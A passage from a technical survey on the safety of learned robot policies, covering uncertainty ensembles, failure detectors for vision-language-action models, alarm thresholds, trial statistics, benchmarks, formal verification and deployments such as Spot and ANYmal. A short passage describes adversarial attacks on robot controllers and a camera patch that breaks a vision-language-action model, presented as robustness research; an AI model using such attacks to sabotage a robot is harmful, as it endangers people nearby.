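They tested the vehicle after degrading its observations of the pedestrian in ways it had not met in training. The total variance rose from 0.36 under training conditions to 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 without the pedestrian's speed, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 without the pedestrian's position. In three of these four conditions, the vehicle collided less often than one that ignored uncertainty. With missing observations, it collided about as often even though its uncertainty was five times the normal level,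 so a high estimate does not always lead to safer choices.

Penalising uncertainty also interfered with learning. When an obstacle stood close to the starting position, a vehicle with a fixed penalty never learned to go around it, and 80 per cent of its runs ended in a collision. Lütjens and colleagues solved this by starting with a negative penalty, so that the vehicle sought out uncertain actions, and raising it later in training. That is reasonable in simulation, but on a physical robot it would encourage risky actions when the predictions are worst, which Kahn and colleagues wanted to avoid.

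### When every network makes the same mistake

Lütjens and colleagues also trained their vehicle with pedestrians who moved aside and tested it with ones who did not, but the estimated uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the inputs may not have been new to the networks, because distant pedestrians of both kinds walk in straight lines, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty. Another possible cause is that they measured the variance of the probabilities, which can be small even when very low scores differ.

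An ensemble has a more basic limitation, because it can only detect errors on which its members differ. Write the score from network $i$ as

$$f_i = f^{*} + b + e_i$$

where $f^{*}$ is the correct score, $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_i$ is the network's own error. The spread of the scores depends only on the $e_i$, because $b$ shifts every score by the same amount.

Suppose a robot trained in buildings without glass doors approaches a closed one. Its camera shows the corridor beyond the door, and five networks give scores of −3.2, −3.1, −3.0, −2.9 and −2.8. Their standard deviation is only 0.16, so the risk-averse estimate is 6 per cent. With the illustrative costs used above, the robot drives into the glass at 1.2 metres per second.

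Adding more networks of the same kind would not help, because bootstrapping resamples the same recordings. If the recordings contain no glass doors, neither will any sample. Networks also share errors when they use the same camera, design or mistaken labels. A sensor that detects glass, such as an ultrasonic rangefinder, would help more. Designers can also test the ensemble on hazards deliberately left out of training, as Lütjens and colleagues did, but they can test only the hazards they think of.

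### Uncertainty about how the robot moves

A collision predictor gives warning of collisions only. An ensemble of *dynamics models*, each of which predicts the robot's next state, can show uncertainty about any movement. If each model predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{mean of } \sigma_i^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu_i}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

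Suppose three models predict that a robot will need 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres to stop on a wet floor, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The noise variance is 0.0025, and the epistemic variance, which is the variance between the three predictions, is 0.0067, so more data from braking on wet floors would remove most of the uncertainty. When a plan has several steps, each model's prediction becomes its input for the next step, so small disagreements can grow. Wendl, Vignola and their colleagues used ensembles of this kind to keep their race cars within a limit during training.

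More data from the training environment can't remove uncertainty about how different the real one will be. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this uncertainty, which they distinguish from epistemic uncertainty. They record each movement in one training environment and create five altered versions of it, with every component of the movement up to 20 per cent larger or smaller. They then estimate the future safety cost of each version and take a weighted average that gives the worst versions the most weight. With their settings, the weights from worst to best are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five costs are 9, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the policy trains on a cost of 6.3 instead of the plain average of 4.4. They apply the same pessimistic weighting to rewards.

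The policies were tested on five simulated tasks with altered physics. A policy met the safety limit if it spent no more than about a tenth of its steps in unsafe states.

| Training method | Safety limit met (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safe reinforcement learning | 51 |
| Altered movements, plain average | 74 |
| Altered movements, weighted towards the worst | 80 |
| Domain randomisation of the property that changed in the test | 76 |
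| Domain randomisation of a different property | 55 |

Imagining altered movements produced most of the improvement, and the pessimistic weighting added six points. The comparison with domain randomisation is useful because designers often do not know which property will differ on the real robot. The method applies the same range of alterations everywhere, so it makes the policy more robust but does not warn the robot when a situation is unfamiliar.

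### Forecasting a failed insertion

A robot can also predict directly whether its current attempt will fail. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a wrench onto a nut with 1 to 2 millimetres of clearance. They trained a second network on 10,000 simulated attempts to estimate the probability of success from the recent positions of the wrench and nut. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again.

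This forecaster was compared with a simple timer, which triggers a retry once enough time has passed that success is unlikely. Each figure is based on 50 attempts on the physical arm.

| Nut size | No retry: success (%) | Timer: success (%) | Forecaster: success (%) | Timer: successes with a retry (%) | Forecaster: successes with a retry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 94 | 100 | 100 | 14 | 8 |
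| Middle | 92 | 96 | 100 | 27 | 14 |
| Smallest | 92 | 94 | 96 | 13 | 2 |

Across all three sizes, failures fell from 11 in 150 attempts to five with the timer and two with the forecaster. The difference between the timer and the forecaster is too small to be sure of, but the forecaster needed fewer retries and finished sooner. Small improvements matter because tightening a nut takes many insertions in a row. Raising the success rate from 92 to 96 per cent raises the chance of 20 consecutive successes from 19 to 44 per cent.

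Liu and colleagues do not report how many failures the forecaster detected or how many of its alarms were false, so a retry before a success could have rescued a failing attempt or interrupted a good one. The difference matters little for this task because an unnecessary retry takes only a few seconds, but it would matter if each alarm called a person.

### Signs of failure inside a large model

Vision-language-action models attempt so many tasks that training a separate failure predictor for each would be impractical. They are also so large that training dozens of copies would take a lot of compute. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) instead uses one small network that takes the large model's internal activations as input and outputs a failure score. Gu and colleagues had noticed that activations from failing attempts resembled one another even when the tasks differed.

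Each score was judged by the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, which is 50 per cent for random guessing. On simulated tasks left out of the detector's training, SAFE averaged 77 to 78 per cent. Scores based on the probabilities that the large model assigned to its own outputs reached 54 to 62 per cent on the two models that provide them. A model may assign a high probability to a wrong movement, or divide the probability between two good ones. Scores based on the disagreement among ten sampled actions reached up to 71 per cent, but generating the samples slowed two of the models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

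An unfamiliar situation also does not always lead to failure. Gu and colleagues argue that treating every departure from past successes as a failure is too strict for a model meant to handle new tasks. FIPER, another detector, combines measures of how unfamiliar the observation is and how much the proposed actions vary, according to *VLA-Scope* (2026).

### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector needs a threshold to decide when a failure score should trigger an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold using recorded successes. In a simple version, engineers record 99 successful attempts and note the highest failure score in each. If they set the threshold at the 90th-lowest of these scores, a new successful attempt will trigger a false alarm with a probability of at most 10 per cent. Gu and colleagues use a threshold that changes during an attempt, as does *FailureSpot* (2026).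 The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its own threshold. Using two scores can catch more failures, but if each causes false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts, together they can cause them in up to 10 per cent.

The guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones. It also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

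Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, also require a minimum rate of early detection. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses a large model's activations and trains only on the part of a failed attempt before the failure becomes visible. A statistical test is then used to find thresholds that meet both requirements with 90 per cent confidence. If none passes, the procedure sets no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the requirements.

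On tasks seen in training, both requirements held in every run with an approved threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs and the early-detection requirement in 57 to 90 per cent. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm limit in 57 to 71 per cent of runs on tasks seen in training and in at most 21 per cent on new ones. The comparison on tasks seen in training is a little unfair to conformal prediction, which guarantees the limit only on average over many calibration sets. The drop on new tasks is more serious and affects both methods.

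Podolinsky and colleagues score failure detectors by the average share of failures they catch in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A detector that randomly stopped attempts at the start would score 20 per cent.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Simulation, new combination of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
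| Simulation, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Physical robot, new task | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The SAFE column is for the version with a memory of earlier steps. On the physical robot, both detectors were only slightly better than random alarms on new tasks. A simpler method, which measures whether the activations are closer to past failures or past successes, scored 71.2 on familiar tasks in the new-skill test but 15.9 on new ones. Detectors are therefore weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where they would be most useful. The scores also depend on the accuracy of Gemini, the Google model that labelled the start of each failure.

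Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that fail, $\beta$ the share of failures detected and $\alpha$ the share of successes that trigger an alarm. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose a robot raises an alarm in 60 per cent of failed attempts ($\beta$) and 20 per cent of successful ones ($\alpha$). If it fails in half its attempts, 75 per cent of its alarms are genuine. If it fails in one attempt in ten, 1,000 attempts produce 60 genuine alarms and 180 false ones, so only 25 per cent are genuine, and 40 failures pass without warning. As the policy improves, $\alpha$ must fall to keep the same share of alarms genuine, unless $\beta$ rises.

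### What the robot should do after an alarm

The right response to uncertainty depends on what the robot is doing. Slowing down suits a small car among static obstacles, but a drone can't stop its rotors in mid-air, and if an arm freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. Retrying works for the wrench because lifting it returns the robot to a position from which it usually succeeds, but it doesn't help once the robot has dropped a glass.

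A robot can hand over control to a person only if that person is watching and has time to act. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes just as the failure becomes apparent. In their main simulated tests, the detector updated every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one update before the failure would give an operator less than half a second. That may be enough for an automatic stop, but probably not for a person to look up, understand the problem and take control. Detection rates would be more useful if researchers also reported how many seconds of warning the robot gave.

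VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a misplaced object. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest taking the three most likely types and preparing for the most dangerous of them by stopping, retrying or calling a person. But on new tasks with the physical robot, the model's top prediction was only 8 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

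In one demonstration, the detector raised an alarm as a gripper was about to miss a toy mushroom. The system paused the policy, moved the gripper towards the mushroom and resumed the policy. The robot then picked up the mushroom. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated such corrections but did not measure how often they succeed or make matters worse.

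## Testing a learned policy before deployment

Failure detectors miss many failures, especially on new tasks, so engineers need to know how often a policy fails before they let a robot run it unattended. They usually estimate this from the success rate in a limited number of trials. The reliability of the estimate depends on the number of trials and how much the conditions varied between them.

### What a run without failures proves

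Suppose a robot fails each attempt with probability $p$, independently of the other attempts. It then completes $n$ attempts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still plausible after such a run, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes 100 attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A single failure in the 100 raises the upper limit to about 4.7 per cent.

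A failure rate of 1 per cent is high for a robot that repeats a task all day. At 60 moves an hour for eight hours, the robot makes 480 moves and about five of them fail. Fewer than one shift in 100 would pass without a failure. For 95 per cent of shifts to be failure-free, the robot could fail only about once in 9,400 moves. Showing that it meets this rate would take about 28,000 moves in a row without a failure, or 58 shifts.

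*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) reports a claim by PIABOT Robotics that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 0.13 per cent, or an average of three failures per shift of that length. This limit holds only if the company did not pick its best shift. A robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 10 per cent chance of completing 2,283 without an error, so over ten such shifts it has about a two-in-three chance of at least one perfect shift.

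The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but trials in one place on one day share the same lighting, batch of parts and gripper wear. People's Daily notes that reflections and dust can disrupt a factory robot's perception. Suppose that on one day in ten, low sun makes a robot fail 5 per cent of its tasks, and that it never fails on other days. Its average failure rate is 0.5 per cent. If the failures were spread evenly across days, the chance of completing 2,283 tasks without an error would be about 0.001 per cent. Because they all happen on bad days, a one-day trial has a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures. To show that fewer than one day in ten is bad, the company would need 29 days without a failure, however many tasks the robot did on each.

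### Nine days on a treadmill

Endurance tests repeat one activity for much longer. In October 2026, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced on X that the company's Figure 03 humanoid had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering about 560 kilometres in 1.2 million steps (Infobae, *Nueve días caminando sin parar*, 2026). He described the test as a side project to expose hardware faults (NTV, *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü*, 2026), and the robot was still walking when he posted. It had a power cable attached, so the test did not cover the battery, which the company says lasts five hours.

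Four days later the total was 679 kilometres and 1.5 million steps, according to Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες*. The robot had averaged 62 kilometres a day at first but only about 30 a day afterwards, so it either slowed down or stood still for part of the time. Infobae notes that the technical conditions of the test are not fully known. The cause could have been a planned change of speed, a repair or something else.

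A list of faults, with the hours of operation before each, would be more informative than the distance. Even if the robot never fell in 679 kilometres, its true fall rate could be as high as one every 226 kilometres, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. At that rate, a humanoid that walked ten kilometres a day would fall about every three weeks. A treadmill also has no thresholds, cables or people to trip over.

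AgiBot's A2 humanoid faced more variety when it walked 106 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai in November 2025. The journey took 56 hours, according to Guinness World Records' *Humanoid robot stuns passersby as it walks over 100 km across China* (2026). A single journey gives little idea of how often such a robot would fail on others.

Figure AI also ran a longer test in May 2026, in which its robots took turns sorting parcels for about 200 hours. NTV reports that they handled 249,560 parcels, or about one every 2.9 seconds. The total does not separate correctly sorted parcels from mistakes, so it does not give a success rate.

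### Environments the policy has never seen

More trials in one room can't show how a policy will behave in another. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) therefore trained policies in one set of simulated environments and tested them in another. The two sets had the same dangers, goals and physical rules but different layouts.

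Kenton and colleagues' simplest environment is a five-by-five grid with one goal and one square of lava. The policy receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava. In the harder version, it sees only nearby squares and uncovers the map as it moves. The researchers counted acceptable failures, in which the policy ran out of time, separately from catastrophes, in which it entered the lava.

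A standard DQN still entered the lava in some new layouts after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. One averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks. The other added a *blocker*, a classifier trained on past catastrophes that rejects any action it classifies as dangerous and moves on to the next best. Both reduced catastrophes significantly. But with more than 100 training layouts, the policy with a blocker reached the goal less often than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe actions.

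The remedies did not carry over to CoinRun, a platform game in which the policy must jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO policies on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels, and combining the five did not significantly reduce falls on new levels. They suspect this is because the fatal move in the grid comes one step before the lava, whereas a bad jump in CoinRun leads to a fall several steps later, when it is too late to prevent it. Disagreement among the five value functions helped predict a fall one step ahead, especially after training on only ten levels, but was less helpful ten steps ahead.

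Neither environment is a robot, and the policies were small. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found an even sharper drop with much larger policies. It tested 30 policies, most of them large pretrained models, on simulated two-armed robots. In 12 of the tasks, half the episodes used the familiar scene, and the other half changed the background, lighting and objects and added as many as 25 pieces of clutter. The policy that scored best in familiar scenes fell from 21.98 points out of 100 to 1.57 in the changed ones. Every policy that scored more than one point in familiar scenes lost at least two-thirds of its score.

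The size of the drop depends on what testers change. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a memory of past attempts to a vision-language-action model so that it could adapt during use without retraining. They tested it on six simulated tasks from its training and six new ones, with 128 randomised scenes per task. The memory raised the average success rate by 17.6 percentage points on the familiar tasks and 7.3 on the new ones. But the original model did slightly better on the new tasks (53.3 per cent) than on the familiar ones (48.6), so the new tasks were probably easier. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they reported only success rates, which do not distinguish a cup left on the table from a cup knocked to the floor.

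### Searching for failures

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose a robot walks on wet floors in 1 per cent of its runs, falls in 10 per cent of those and never falls on dry floors. It falls once in 1,000 runs overall. In 1,000 random tests, about ten would have a wet floor, and there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no fall at all. If engineers instead wet the floor in half the tests, they should see about 50 falls. They can then recover the real rate by weighting each fall:

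$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [\text{fall in test } i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the condition in test $i$, $P$ is its probability in normal use and $Q$ is its probability in the tests. Each fall on a wet floor gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so 50 such falls in 1,000 tests give the correct rate of 0.001.

Engineers often don't know which conditions are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict dangerous conditions from the failures of weaker versions of the same policy, such as those from earlier in training. In tests on a simulated humanoid and car, their method found failures in minutes to hours, while random testing took days.

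An *adversarial attack* looks for the worst case, without estimating how often it would occur. In a simple form, it searches for a sequence of small disturbances $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} P(\text{fall} \mid \delta_1,\dots,\delta_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps each disturbance small enough to be realistic. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Fan Shi and colleagues (2024) attacked learned controllers for four-legged robots in this way, disturbing the sensor readings and speed commands and pushing the robot's body. Even state-of-the-art controllers, trained to withstand noise and shoves, failed under well-chosen sequences of small disturbances, both in simulation and on a real robot.

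Such a controller can withstand random noise but fail under attack because random errors largely cancel. Fifty one-unit errors typically add up to about seven units if each is equally likely to be positive or negative, but to 50 if they are all in the same direction. An attacker can also time a push for the moment when the robot has least support. Domain randomisation rarely produces such sequences, so the policy gets little practice with them during training.

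Fan Shi and colleagues used the attacks they found to retrain the policy, which made it more robust. But retraining may repair only the weaknesses that the search found. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents to beat simulated humanoids in simple games. The opponents often won by moving strangely rather than by playing well. Retraining a humanoid protected it against the known opponent, but a newly trained opponent beat it in a different way. A retrained walking policy therefore needs a new search for weaknesses.

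Later attacks target a robot's camera input. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view and reduced success on some simulated tasks to zero. Such a patch is unlikely to appear by accident, so this is mainly evidence about sabotage, whereas a badly timed series of joystick commands could occur in normal use.

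### Benchmarks that count harm and benchmarks that count success

A benchmark gives every policy the same tasks and scoring, so what it measures influences what researchers try to improve. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) at OpenAI designed Safety Gym to measure safety separately from performance. Its simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. The benchmark counts unsafe steps, and the experiments set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

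Safety Gym also reports the cost rate over all of training, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. A policy can finish training within the limit after averaging 50 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, which amounts to 500,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training. In the original experiments, Lagrangian methods met the limit more reliably than constrained policy optimisation, despite the latter's stronger theory. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, added more robots and tasks, including some that use only camera images.

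These tests are useful for comparing training algorithms, but their robots and hazards are much simpler than those in a kitchen. Benchmarks for robot arms have more realistic tasks but mostly measure how often the robot succeeds. RoboDojo, one of the most thorough, has 42 simulated tasks, with 50 episodes per task, and 18 tasks on three types of real two-armed robot, with ten trials per task. For the real trials, staff restore the scene by matching the live camera view to a stored image. Three people then score each recording without knowing which policy produced it.

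The table shows the best success rate for each ability in simulation, compared with experts who operated the simulated robot remotely.

| Ability | Best policy (%) | Human operators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 9.3 | 87.8 |
| Precise movement | 12.0 | 64.0 |
| Long sequences of steps | 14.9 | 74.3 |
| Remembering earlier events | 12.1 | 74.3 |
| Following new kinds of instruction | 1.7 | 79.8 |

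The best overall policy averaged 8.8 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the operators. On the real robots, the best policy succeeded in 12.8 per cent of trials and the operators in all of them. The operators had helped to record the training data, so they knew the tasks well, but their familiarity can't explain such a large gap.

Amin and colleagues reported success rates above 90 per cent after their model had practised each task, whereas the real-robot policies in RoboDojo trained on 100 demonstrations per task. A high success rate after practice on one task is weak evidence of how well the same model would do on another.

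Simulated results also did not reliably predict real ones. Among the ten policies tested in both settings, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. Chen and colleagues caution that the simulated and real tasks differ, so the change in rank does not directly measure the simulator's errors.

They also repeated the real trials three times for three policies. Overall success rates were stable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. But on one task, putting an object in a safe, one policy's success rate had a standard deviation of 23.1 points. With ten trials per run, this means one run had four more or four fewer successes than each of the other two. A claim about a single task therefore needs far more than ten trials.

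RoboDojo's leaderboard lists each policy's success rate and a score for partial progress, but not collisions, excessive force or emergency stops. In the RoboDojo paper, Chen and colleagues report that a policy called DM0 often moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely or intervene. DM0 scored zero on every real task, so its scores did not distinguish it from a robot that stood still. The researchers conclude that task success alone is not enough to judge a policy for real use.

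Researchers have started to combine the two kinds of benchmark. *SafeVLA* (Borong Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured unsafe behaviour separately from success while a vision-language-action model carried out simulated household tasks. RoboDojo could count unsafe behaviour on real robots with little new equipment, since it already records every trial on video and has an emergency stop. Without that count, a policy that succeeds slightly more often can rank higher even if it breaks things much more often.

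### Proving properties of a network

*Formal verification* replaces trials with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. Suppose a small network receives the distance $d$ to a wall in metres and outputs a speed in metres per second:

$$v = \max(0,\ 2d - 0.1) - \max(0,\ d - 0.5)$$

At any distance up to 0.1 metres from the wall, the first term is at most 0.1 and the second is zero, so the robot's commanded speed never exceeds 0.1 metres per second. Trials could not establish this for every distance in that range, because there are infinitely many.

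Over a wider range, simple bounds become too pessimistic. For distances up to one metre, the first term can reach 1.9 and the second can be as low as zero, so the simple bound on the top speed is 1.9. The true maximum is 1.4, because the two terms can't take those values at the same distance. An exact method finds this maximum by treating each unit's on and off states as separate cases. Two units give at most four cases, but 300 units give up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Verification programs rule out most of these cases without examining them one by one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

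Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a program called Reluplex to check networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 units. Newer programs can handle networks with millions of parameters, but mainly for narrower questions, such as whether any tiny change to a particular photograph would change the label the network gives it.

A robot adds a further difficulty because each action changes the next input. A proof that the robot never hits a wall has to follow every possible state through many steps, and the overestimate of the set of possible states at each step carries into the next. Programs that do this generally work with small networks and simulated systems with few state variables. One of the larger standard test problems, a quadrotor, has 12 state variables.

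Swift's racing policy has only 256 hidden units, so its size alone would not prevent formal verification. But a proof about its flight would also need reliable limits on the aerodynamics and on the errors of the camera-based position estimate. Vision-language-action models are harder to verify because they have billions of parameters. They also take images as input, which makes it hard even to state the property to be proved. For example, nobody has a formula that identifies every image containing a child's hand, although an engineer can define "within 0.1 metres of a wall" exactly.

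Engineers can verify a small safety filter more easily than the learned policy itself. Thumm and Althoff verified the filter instead of the policy for their simulated robot arm. Engineers still have to test for hazards that the filter can't measure.

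## Where learned policies are in use

Few learned policies have moved from tests like these into everyday use, and most of those that have control how a robot walks. Tang and colleagues graded each method in their survey by where it had worked:

| Level | Where the method has worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | Varied laboratory conditions |
| 3 | Real use, under confined conditions |
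| 4 | Real use, under varied and representative conditions |
| 5 | Commercial products |

By these definitions, ANYmal's first tests on flat ground would be at level 1 or 2, and its hike up the Etzel at level 4.

Tang and colleagues had to rely on researchers' reports of their own work, often based on a single real-world trial. They also ignored how hard the task was, so a simple skill in a shop ranks above a difficult one in a laboratory. Levels 1 to 4 describe test conditions, but level 5 requires only that a company sells the result, and the company need not publish how often it fails.

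In 2024, Tang and colleagues considered four-legged walking mature. They considered two-legged robots and drones less mature, partly because a control error is more likely to make them fall or crash. Manipulation had produced many impressive demonstrations but few deployments. Interaction with people was the least mature area, with results between levels 0 and 3 and the least success in tasks where a person and a robot physically collaborate.

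This order mostly follows how easily a robot can practise. In a shorter version of the survey, Tang and colleagues note that the most mature methods usually learn in simulation, which suits walking because its physics is fairly easy to model. Nobody can yet simulate a human colleague well, and practising with a real one takes up that person's time.

The next table applies the same levels to evidence published by October 2026. "Not stated" means the published accounts do not identify what the method controls.

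| Field | System | Reinforcement learning controls | Other methods control | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | Spot | Stepping strategy | Detailed movement | 5 | Company's technical account |
| Four-legged walking | ANYmal | Walking | Mission scheduling | 5 | Company's technical account |
| Doorstep delivery | RIVR (formerly Swiss-Mile) | Walking, driving and local navigation, in a prototype | Waypoints | 3 or 4 | Research trial, company pilots |
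| Warehouse grasping | Covariant, Ambi Robotics | Choice of grasp | Arm movement | 5 | Company reports, to 2024 |
| Assembly | Research robots | Fitting parts together | Often a planned path | 1 to 3 | Published experiments |
| Factory humanoids | HMND 01 | Not stated | Not stated | 3 at most | Company figures |
| Household humanoids | Figure's robots | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Company figures |
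| Wheeled navigation | Research robots | Avoiding obstacles | Often mapping and route planning | Mostly 3 or below | Survey, 2024 |
| Road vehicles | 100-car test | Cruise control | Hand-set limits | 3 | Survey, 2024 |
| Balloons | Loon | Changes of altitude | Choice of destination | 5, until 2021 | Published experiment |
| Work with people | Research robots | Varies | Varies | 0 to 3 | Survey, 2024 |

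### Spot and ANYmal

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. Customers were already using it before reinforcement learning was added to its walking software. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes the older software, which used *model predictive control*, in which a program predicts the robot's motion with a physics model and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. Spot ran dozens of these predictions at once, each with a different plan for its next steps, and a scoring program picked the best in less than a millisecond. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls.

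This design used a lot of the robot's computing power. It was also hard to improve, because an engineer who adjusted the scoring to prevent one kind of fall could cause another. Boston Dynamics therefore trained a policy to make the strategic choice and kept one predictive controller to carry it out. If $z$ stands for a stepping strategy, $o$ for what the robot senses and $u$ for the resulting commands, the change is roughly

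$$u = \text{MPC}\left(\arg\max_{z \in \{z_1,\dots,z_n\}} \text{score}(z)\right) \quad\longrightarrow\quad u = \text{MPC}\left(\pi_\theta(o)\right)$$

The policy learned from more than a million simulations in which the stairs, surfaces and friction varied at random. It received a higher reward for following commands without falling or bumping into things.

Before releasing the policy, the company compared it with the old software in hundreds of simulated scenarios. It then ran the policy on a test fleet that walks day and night for more than 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to about 12 robots walking nonstop. A fleet of this size can measure how often rare falls happen. Suppose the old software fell once in 500 hours and the new one once in 1,000. In a week of testing each, the old software would fall about four times and the new one about twice, which is too small a difference to prove much.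 Over ten weeks, the totals would be about 40 and 20, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

When a test robot falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and add it to the training or test scenarios. This doesn't work for falls that the simulator can't reproduce. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery ground, but gives no new figure. The "hundreds of hours" figure is for the older controller, so it is evidence that Spot was reliable but doesn't show that learning made it reliable.

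The company also acknowledges that this hybrid design inherits most of the limits of the physics model. It separately sells a research kit that lets a policy command Spot's joints directly. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, used the kit for what they describe as the first public demonstration of an end-to-end learned policy on the robot. They also measured the statistical difference between data from the real robot and simulated data. Customers received the hybrid design, not this research policy, in Spot's version 4.0 software.

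ANYmal depends more heavily on learning. ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* describes the company's walking software, Trekker, which builds on the work of Hwangbo, Lee and their colleagues. Trekker learns entirely in simulation, and ANYbotics tests each new version on physical robots before sending it to the whole fleet. The company reports that the learned software is much more robust than the optimisation-based kind and can handle steep, open grated stairs, which are common on industrial sites. That account does not include a fall rate.

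There is better evidence that customers use the robot. ANYbotics claims more than 50 customers and over 120,000 autonomous inspections a month, according to Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections*. That is about 80 a day per customer, so an "inspection" probably means checking one piece of equipment rather than completing a whole patrol. The total does not show how many patrols ended early or needed a person to rescue the robot.

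ANYbotics has also begun delivering ANYmal X, a version for places with explosive gases. Its battery and leg motors have flameproof casings, its computer sits in sealed chambers filled with nitrogen, and automatic cut-offs respond to high temperatures. These protections don't depend on the walking policy, just as a torque cap limits a robot arm even at the start of training, when its movements are random.

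### Robots that deliver to the door

Swiss-Mile, a spin-off from ETH Zurich, put wheels on a legged robot so it could drive along pavements and climb stairs. Its research prototype travelled more than six miles through Zurich and Seville with minimal human intervention, according to IoT World Today's *Wheeled Robots Urban Maneuverability Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning*. One learned policy guided the robot around obstacles and another moved its legs and wheels. "Minimal" is too vague for a business case, because the number of robots one operator can oversee depends on how often each needs help.

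The company renamed itself RIVR in early 2025, and Amazon bought it in March 2026. Wessling (2026), in *Amazon acquires robotic doorstep delivery provider RIVR*, lists two earlier deployments, one with the parcel company Veho in Austin and one with the food delivery platform Just Eat Takeaway.com in Zurich. She does not report delivery counts, failure rates or which skills of the current RIVR TWO robot came from reinforcement learning.

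Amazon has bought a company that makes four-legged robots and plans for the robots to carry packages from van to door alongside human drivers, according to Small (2026) in *Amazon Just Bought a Company That Makes Four-Legged Robots*. Boston Dynamics is testing a Spot robot with a conveyor belt for the same job (Popa, 2026, *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*).

Neither project is yet evidence of a working delivery service. Amazon tested an earlier wheeled robot, Scout, in four areas of the United States and cancelled it in 2022 because, according to Wessling, it did not meet customers' expectations. A robot with a mature walking policy can still fail as a product, since delivery also requires opening gates, finding the right door and costing less than a person.

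### Choosing a grasp in a warehouse

Warehouse robots have to pick up thousands of different items, many of which they have never handled. A common method is to propose many possible grasps, estimate each one's chance of success from a camera image, and try the best:

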